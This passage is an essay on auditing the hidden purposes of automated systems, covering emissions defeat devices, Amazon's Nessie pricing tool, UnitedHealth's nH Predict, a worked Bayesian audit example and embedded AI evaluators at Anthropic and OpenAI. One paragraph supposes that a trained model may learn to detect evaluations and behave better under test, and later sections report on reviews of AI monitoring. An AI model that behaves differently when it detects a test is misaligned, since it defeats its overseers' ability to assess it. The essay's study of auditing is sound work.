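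But test results can differ from ordinary behaviour for other reasons. Most cars adjust their emission controls when they climb a steep hill or pull a heavy load, as Scientific American pointed out when the scandal broke. American rules allow some of these adjustments, for example to protect the engine. If the test schedule includes no steep hills, the car will emit less in the laboratory than on the road, even if its software doesn't detect the test.

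Contag and colleagues describe a harder case from the early 1990s. Some Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but produced too much carbon monoxide. Regulators missed the excess because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors was fined $11 million. The richer mixture had a purpose unrelated to the tests, which was to prevent stalling, but the company may well have noticed that the tests would not catch the extra carbon monoxide.

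The Fiat 500X case falls between the Cadillac and Volkswagen cases. The car's software cleans a trap for nitrogen oxides less often once the engine has run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as the standard tests last. A timer could have an engineering reason, but the documentation calls one set of rules "homologation", meaning official vehicle approval, and the other "real driving". These names are better evidence than most because an engineer has little reason to invent a label that makes the product look worse. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test.

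A trained model can behave better in tests even if nobody wrote a rule to recognise them. Its developers may have corrected faults only in situations that resembled their tests, or the model may have learned to detect signs of an evaluation. In either case, the difference in behaviour is evidence about the training. Before drawing any conclusion about the developers' motives, an auditor would need to know whether they had noticed the difference.

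An investigator can separate these explanations by changing something that matters only for recognising the test. For example, they could turn the steering wheel during a laboratory run while keeping the speed, load and temperature the same. If emissions rose sharply, the engine's operating requirements could not explain the increase.

The settings matter as well as the code. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, wrote the logic for both carmakers, which then enabled it through settings they could change themselves. In some April 2013 software for a Volkswagen pickup, the test recognition was present but deactivated. Anyone who read only the code would have found the same device and missed that it was inactive.

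### Amazon's Project Nessie

The purpose of Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm that Amazon used in the 2010s, is still in dispute. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023. The FTC says that the algorithm's "sole purpose" was to raise prices (quoted by Courthouse News) and that it took more than a billion dollars from Americans between 2014 and 2019.

According to the FTC, Nessie identified products for which other online shops would follow Amazon if it raised its price. Suppose a kettle costs Amazon $14, and both Amazon and a rival whose software copies Amazon's prices sell it for $20. Nessie predicts that the rival will follow an increase, so Amazon raises its price to $22. The rival does the same, and shoppers can't find the kettle cheaper elsewhere.

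The FTC cites internal evidence for its theory. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the complaint alleges that Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other retailers tracked its prices, and that it paused Nessie during its Prime Day sale and the holiday season. The complaint also quotes a 2022 message about using "our old friend Nessie" again. According to the complaint text published by GeekWire, Amazon considered the project "an incredible success" and switched it off when outsiders were paying attention.

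Amazon says the FTC has badly misrepresented the tool. Its spokesman, Tim Doyle, told reporters that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from driving prices "so low that they were unsustainable". In Fortune (2023) he added that it ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended and was scrapped. The FTC's complaint makes Amazon's stated purpose more plausible, because it describes other Amazon software that copies rivals' prices to the penny, down as well as up. If a rival clears out its kettles at $11, for example, that software matches the price and Amazon loses $3 on each sale until something raises the price back to $16.

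Both accounts therefore describe a program that raises a price and depends on others following, but they differ on where the price started. If Amazon is right, Nessie should have acted mostly on products selling near or below cost, and stopped once their prices had recovered. If the FTC is right, Nessie should have acted wherever rivals were likely to follow, including on many products that already earned a healthy margin. Investigators could probably settle much of this from Amazon's records of prices and costs, regardless of what anyone wrote in an email.

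The statements are harder to weigh. "An incredible success" and the complaint's claim that Amazon considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to make Nessie more effective are both hard to reconcile with "didn't work as intended". But the two descriptions could come from different people judging different years. The pauses are also ambiguous. Amazon may have been avoiding attention, but shops often avoid running unusual software during their busiest weeks. The auditor would want to know whether Amazon paused other pricing experiments at the same time.

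The FTC bases its Nessie claim on a law against unfair methods of competition rather than on the monopoly law behind most of the case, as the law firm BCLP explains. A judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over Nessie, Law360 reported.

The two sides are also fighting over missing records. In February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon's executives had used auto-deleting messages to hide evidence, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Amazon says it hid nothing. In July the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice, and to recheck the rest. This dispute mainly concerns Amazon's rules for sellers, so it provides little direct evidence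 about Nessie. Missing messages are most suspicious when people delete them because an investigation is coming, as Volkswagen's employees did. A deletion setting chosen years earlier for every conversation is much weaker evidence of concealment.

The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the trial can start then. Until then, the purpose that the FTC ascribes to the algorithm remains an allegation, though Amazon admits using it.

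### nH Predict and the people told to follow it

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used it through its subsidiary naviHealth for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older people. The company describes the tool as a guide for planning care, and says that it does not decide what the insurance will cover. Press reports in 2023 gave a different picture, in which managers expected staff to keep patients' stays very close to the predicted length. As of September 2026, the court hearing a lawsuit over the tool had not decided whether they did.

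If the reports are right, the tool had a purpose that nobody could find in its code. Suppose it predicts 17 days for each of five patients, who in fact need between 12 and 23. The last two columns show what happens if managers set staff a target:

| Patient | Days needed | Target: within a day of the prediction, either way | Target: no more than a day over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 12 |
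| B | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| D | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| E | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 85 | 85 | 79 |

The software and its forecast are identical in all three columns. Without a target, staff can use the forecast to plan and still give each patient the days they need, but a target turns the forecast into a rule, and patient E loses five days of care. The kind of target is also evidence of the motive. A rule that works in both directions saves no days here, so a manager who wanted consistency might choose it, whereas the one-sided rule saves six. An auditor should therefore find out whether anybody ever questioned staff about a stay that was too *short*.

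Targets can also make a tool look better than it is. In the example, the forecast differs from the number of days patients needed by 3.2 on average, but from the number they were given under the two-sided target by only 0.8. Anyone who checked the tool against the insurer's records would conclude that it had become four times as accurate. If its developers later retrained it on those stays, it would learn the target's effect on length of stay as though it reflected medical need.

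To find a purpose of this kind, an auditor has to look at performance reviews, bonus rules, training slides and records of what happened to employees who did not follow the forecast. A European regulator would not normally use these materials to determine a system's intended purpose, and an engineer asked to inspect the model would have no reason to open them.

The families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The court held that federal law displaced several of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own plans (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plan materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026), and the plaintiffs say that using nH Predict was inconsistent with this. They could therefore win by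 showing who or what made the decisions, without proving why UnitedHealth wanted them made that way.

The case could still produce good evidence about purpose. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth opposed the plaintiffs' requests for documents, but a magistrate judge ordered it on 9 March 2026 to hand over a wide range of them. The documents include internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

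More recent rulings have been about procedure. UnitedHealth asked to add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would undo a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. At that point the two sides were still preparing their evidence, and the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth had broken its promises.

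### What a mistake would have left behind

For each system, an auditor can ask what the records would probably contain if nobody had been hiding anything:

| System | If the cause had been a mistake | What is established so far |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Extra pollution would have followed load or temperature, and repairs would have reduced it on the road | Researchers found the test recognition in the code, and the company admitted its purpose |
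| Project Nessie | A tool for rescuing very low prices would have spread to healthy ones by accident, and somebody would have reported the extra profit as a fault | Amazon admits using it to influence prices; the aim of raising prices across shops is alleged and denied |
| nH Predict | Staff would have trusted the forecast too much without being told to, and managers would have reminded them to use their judgment | UnitedHealth admits using it as a guide; the staff targets and the use of forecasts to end care are alleged |

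Volkswagen's records show that its engineers understood the software, objected to it and then improved it, which is almost the opposite of what a mistake would have left. The most useful missing record for Nessie is probably the measure that its team reported to managers. A team trying to prevent ruinous prices would have counted the products it saved from them, but it might have called the result an "incredible success" just as a team counting extra profit might.

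nH Predict is the least clear, because proof of the targets would not be proof of a pretext. A manager might sincerely believe that nursing homes keep patients longer than necessary, and set a target to correct that. If the manager also told members as much, the two sides would have an honest disagreement about care. Setting the target without checking what happened to patients like E would be negligent. It becomes a pretext if managers knew that the forecast was overruling clinicians and went on telling members that clinicians decided, so the documents to look for are the ones that told managers how often staff had wanted to give a patient more time.

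## Weighing artifacts that contradict each other

The families suing UnitedHealth have a court order to help them get the missing documents, but most auditors have to judge from the records they already hold, which often contradict each other. In the benefits office, the manual describes a program for finding overpayments, while the label, the lowered threshold and the declined fix are all consistent with an office that wants to pay out less. An auditor can't decide between these readings by counting the records on each side, because one good record can be stronger evidence than several poor ones.

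### A procedure

An auditor can work through a conflict like this in six steps:

1. Fix which question about purpose the audit will answer, and write it down before opening the files.
2. List the rival answers. Include incompetence, because badly run offices leave records that look a lot like those of scheming ones.
3. For each artifact, ask how likely it would be to exist if each answer were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the artifact favours one answer over the other.
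4. Discount anything that the audited organisation could cheaply have staged.
5. Look for a test on which the surviving answers disagree, and run it.
6. Report what remains undecided, including the records that the auditor asked for and did not get.

Each ratio then multiplies the odds, as in the test of the video site's recommender.

### The benefits program in numbers

Suppose the auditor wants to know why the office keeps the program. The office may want to cut payments, whether or not people are owed them, or it may want to find overpayments, whether it does this well or badly. Based on what the auditor knows of similar offices, the auditor starts with odds of 1 to 6 for the first explanation, a probability of about 14 per cent.

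| Artifact | Chance of finding it if the office wants to cut payments | Chance if it wants to find overpayments | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual describing a program that finds overpayments | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Label that counts only excess payments | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Threshold lowered at the end of the budget year | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Fix for wrongful stops declined | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 1 |

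The final odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80 per cent.

Incompetence matters most in the last row. Suppose a well-run office that wanted accuracy would decline such a fix only 5 per cent of the time, but a muddled one, short of engineers and behind on everything, would decline it half the time. If a third of accuracy-minded offices are muddled, the overall chance is

⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 50% = 20%

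and the ratio is 80 / 20 = 4. An auditor who forgot about muddled offices would have used 80 / 5 = 16 and finished at 16 to 1. (The one-third is a guess too, and a full calculation would revise it as each record came in.)

Multiplying also assumes that each record adds something new. Suppose the auditor finds minutes of a budget meeting at which the finance department told managers to save money and put off engineering work. The lowered threshold and the declined fix both followed from that meeting, so they are largely two traces of one decision. If together they count as 4 instead of 2 × 4 = 8, the odds become

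1/6 × 1 × 3 × 4 = 2

or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. The auditor should therefore ask how likely the declined fix was *given* that the managers had already lowered the threshold.

### Why the manual counts for nothing

An office that wanted to withhold money would be just as likely to write in its manual that it was looking for overpayments as an office that really was, because the public would not accept the real reason. The statement is therefore not evidence for either purpose.

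The manual may still be accurate. It establishes the stated purpose, and a regulator applying the European definition of intended purpose would give it a lot of weight. If the manual also told staff to set savings targets, that would be strong evidence against the office, since its writers had nothing to gain by inventing it. A rule that staff must restore a wrongly stopped payment within three days would favour the office if staff follow it, because following it costs money.

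The same reasoning applies to explanations that arrive late. Suppose the managers give the auditor a note saying they declined the fix because no engineers were free. If they certainly wrote it at the time, the auditor might expect such a note from 60 per cent of accuracy-minded offices and 15 per cent of the others. That ratio of 1/4 would lower the odds from 2:1 to 1:2. But if the managers could have written the note last week, an office with something to hide would produce one about as often as an honest office, and the ratio would be roughly 1. A ticket from the day of the decision, in a log that managers can't edit, would keep the ratio close to 1/4.

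Gaps in the records need similar care. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers do most of the documenting and so choose which consequences to record. Developers also have a reason to avoid finding out about harm, since a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about. If the benefits office never counted its wrongful stops, it may have avoided doing so deliberately or may just have been disorganized. The missing count would be stronger evidence of a deliberate choice if someone had offered to count them and the managers had refused.

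### A test that separates the answers

With the odds at 2 to 1, the auditor should look for something that the two answers predict differently. The obvious test is to offer the office two engineers, free of charge, to make the fix. A refusal would suggest that the office doesn't want the fix, but acceptance would mean little, because managers who know that an auditor is watching will probably accept whether or not they want it.

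Old records make a better test because nobody can change what they did last year. Suppose that in the same month, the managers considered another request that needed about as much engineering time as the fix and would have let the program stop payments two weeks sooner. If they declined the fix because they lacked engineers, they should have put this request off too. Suppose also that an office bent on cutting payments would approve the request 75 per cent of the time, and an accuracy-minded office that had just declined the fix would approve it 25 per cent of the time. An approval then multiplies the odds that the office wants to cut payments by 3, to 6 to 1. A refusal divides them by 3, to 2 to 3, and the auditor would conclude that the office probably wants accuracy after all.

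Whatever the result, the auditor would report the question, the odds under each assumption about the budget meeting, and the explanations the evidence has not ruled out. Even at 6 to 1, the odds would not prove a pretext, because the people who wrote the manual may not have known why the managers kept the program.

### What existing audit methods ask

Companies that audit their own systems already collect many of these records. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In scoping, auditors review why the company wants the product and which principles it should meet. In mapping, they record who contributed to it, interview them, and go through earlier versions. They then collect the design documents and the records of data and models, and use these to decide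 what to test.

Raji and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm might break up a family, and a missed case might lead to a child's death. They argue that choosing which error to avoid is a value judgment, so auditors should get the team to state its values. If anyone had done this at the benefits office before launch, the files would show whether the developers thought missing an overpayment was worse than wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

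Unlike an audit of purpose, though, the framework compares a product with principles the company has declared, and gives auditors no particular reason to doubt the declaration. Raji and colleagues also let auditors make a team write missing documents, or write them themselves. That is sensible for improving a product, but an audit of purpose should discount a rationale written two years late for an auditor. American makers of medical devices avoid the problem because the law requires them to keep a design history file during development.

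Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) address purpose more directly in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. They want every audit of a consequential system to identify who selected the objective, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation. For public bodies, they want supplier contracts to guarantee access to change logs and incident reports. The 30 per cent in the table is a guess, and a dated list of the labels that the benefits developers had considered would let the auditor make a better estimate.

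Critics of this idea say that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators or courts, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail only protects it from scrutiny. This seems right, since an auditor can find out who chose a label without judging the choice.

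### Who has to prove it

Odds of 2 to 1 might justify further questions, but hardly a public accusation. How high the odds must be depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats assigning this burden as choosing a null hypothesis, the claim an auditor accepts until the evidence overturns it.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows why the choice of presumption matters. It requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant", without specifying what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies, the employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely overturns the presumption, whereas an employer whose tool is presumed not to comply has an incentive to release more. A significance test can reject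 a presumption but can't confirm it, so a tool that passes an audit that presumed compliance has not been shown to be fair.

The benefits office would respond to the same incentives. If the auditor presumed good faith and required odds of 20 to 1 to overturn that presumption, managers would benefit from keeping no minutes. The office would probably produce the engineer's estimate quickly if it had to show that it was not withholding money people were owed. The second rule suits an organisation that holds all the records, but it would punish honest offices that keep their files badly.

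The statistical method does not transfer completely. For a gap in hiring rates, an auditor can work out how often a test would wrongly condemn a fair tool. Nobody can do that for motives, because nobody has a large sample of offices whose real reasons are known. The method's warning about repeated tests does carry over. If an auditor checks twenty unrelated patterns, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious by accident, the chance that at least one will is

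1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An auditor should therefore list the checks in advance and report the ones that came out in the office's favour.

### How access limits the conclusion

Auditors who apply the same method correctly can reach different odds because they have seen different records. An auditor of the benefits program who had only the manual and the training code would stop at 1 to 2. Adding the history of the threshold would bring the odds to even, and adding the change records would bring them to 4 to 1. Only an auditor who also read the minutes of the budget meeting would lower them to 2 to 1. So an outsider who finds little evidence of a hidden aim has not cleared the office, and deeper access does not always raise the odds.

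Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's rules for these requests, in force since October 2025, mention A/B test results as an example of data they can request. Those results are some of the best evidence of what a platform selects for. Researchers could also ask for the settings missing from X's published code.

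The right covers only research on systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children's wellbeing, or on what the platform does about them. Researchers interested in a system's purpose would have to show how it bears on such a risk. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, though it must suggest another way to provide the data. Platforms do not always cooperate. In December 2025, the Commission fined X for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law doesn't apply to benefits offices, so an outsider studying one would depend on freedom-of-information requests, as La Quadrature du Net did in France.

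The same Act requires large platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit. Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they work under contract to the platform. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* classes them as external and reserves "third-party" for auditors the platform did not hire. Anyone weighing an audit report should find out who hired the auditor, since the label alone may not show this.

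### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have desks, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

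Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

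A review that METR published that October, under older and stricter terms, shows how much private material can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to judge its monitoring of its models weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the public report correctly could therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

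The November results were more mixed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

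Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of one claim in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public claim was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

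All three reports are about risk and speed. An evaluator with the same access could probably also read the launch reviews and messages that show why a company keeps a system, if the agreed scope allowed it. Readers would then have to take the evaluator's word for much of the evidence, so they would also have to weigh the evaluator's independence.

### Invented numbers and auditors' values

Nobody knows that the odds against the benefits office should start at 1 to 6. A campaigner might begin at 1 to 2 and a minister at 1 to 20. The auditor can deal with this fairly well by publishing the combined likelihood ratio, which is 24 if the records are separate and 12 if two of them share a cause, and letting readers apply it to their own starting point:

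| Starting odds | Records separate (× 24) | Two records share a cause (× 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 12 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

The minister and the campaigner still disagree, but only the minister's view depends on what happened at the budget meeting, so the minister should look into that meeting next.

The ratios are invented too, which is a more serious problem. If they were 2 for the label, 1.5 for the threshold and 2 for the declined fix, the combined ratio would be 6 and the auditor would finish at even odds. Some of these figures can come from data. For example, the 30 per cent in the table would be a measurement if 30 of 100 comparable offices with healthy budgets also lowered their thresholds in the last quarter. The figures for offices that secretly want to cut payments will always be less reliable, because those offices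 hide their aim. An auditor should probably treat the result as accurate to within a factor of two or three, and distrust any report that gives it to a decimal place.

Auditors' values also affect the result, mostly through what they choose to examine. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a coin toss. Statisticians find it hard to make a biased coin, because the bias usually comes from the way somebody tosses it. One auditor might test only the coin and another might include the person tossing it, but neither test would answer someone who objects to deciding the matter by a coin toss. Similarly, after an audit found that facial analysis software was least accurate on darker-skinned women, the companies improved it, but critics of police surveillance had never wanted the police to have more accurate software.

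Stating the question in advance makes the choice of question visible, but not neutral. An auditor who asks why the benefits office keeps its program has already decided that the reason matters more than the program's accuracy, and somebody who cares only about accuracy can reasonably ignore the answer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that audits should open such arguments to the public instead of trying to settle them. That works for choosing the question, but it is less convincing once the question is fixed, because whether the managers had free engineers that month is a matter of fact.

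### Audits used as cover

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak audit can make bad practices look acceptable. Google submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Such assessments check a firm against its own goals, so they are about as informative as the benefits office's manual. Geiger and colleagues describe another case, in which the recruitment software company HireVue hired an independent firm that found no bias, but HireVue did not let the firm examine the most controversial features, such as facial analysis.

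An auditor can prevent some of this by publishing the scope, the requests that the company refused and whether redactions affected the conclusions, as METR did, so that readers can weigh the audit properly. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) points out that without those details, outsiders struggle to verify even that a system was audited. A company would be happy to publish a favourable audit of its least controversial features whether or not it had a bad result to hide, so the HireVue result is hardly evidence about the other features.

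A company can open itself to an auditor without giving the auditor any power over it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report two years later was scathing. The company's chief operating officer replied that it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to adopt any. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against embedded evaluators, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and only a law could stop it from withdrawing that access.
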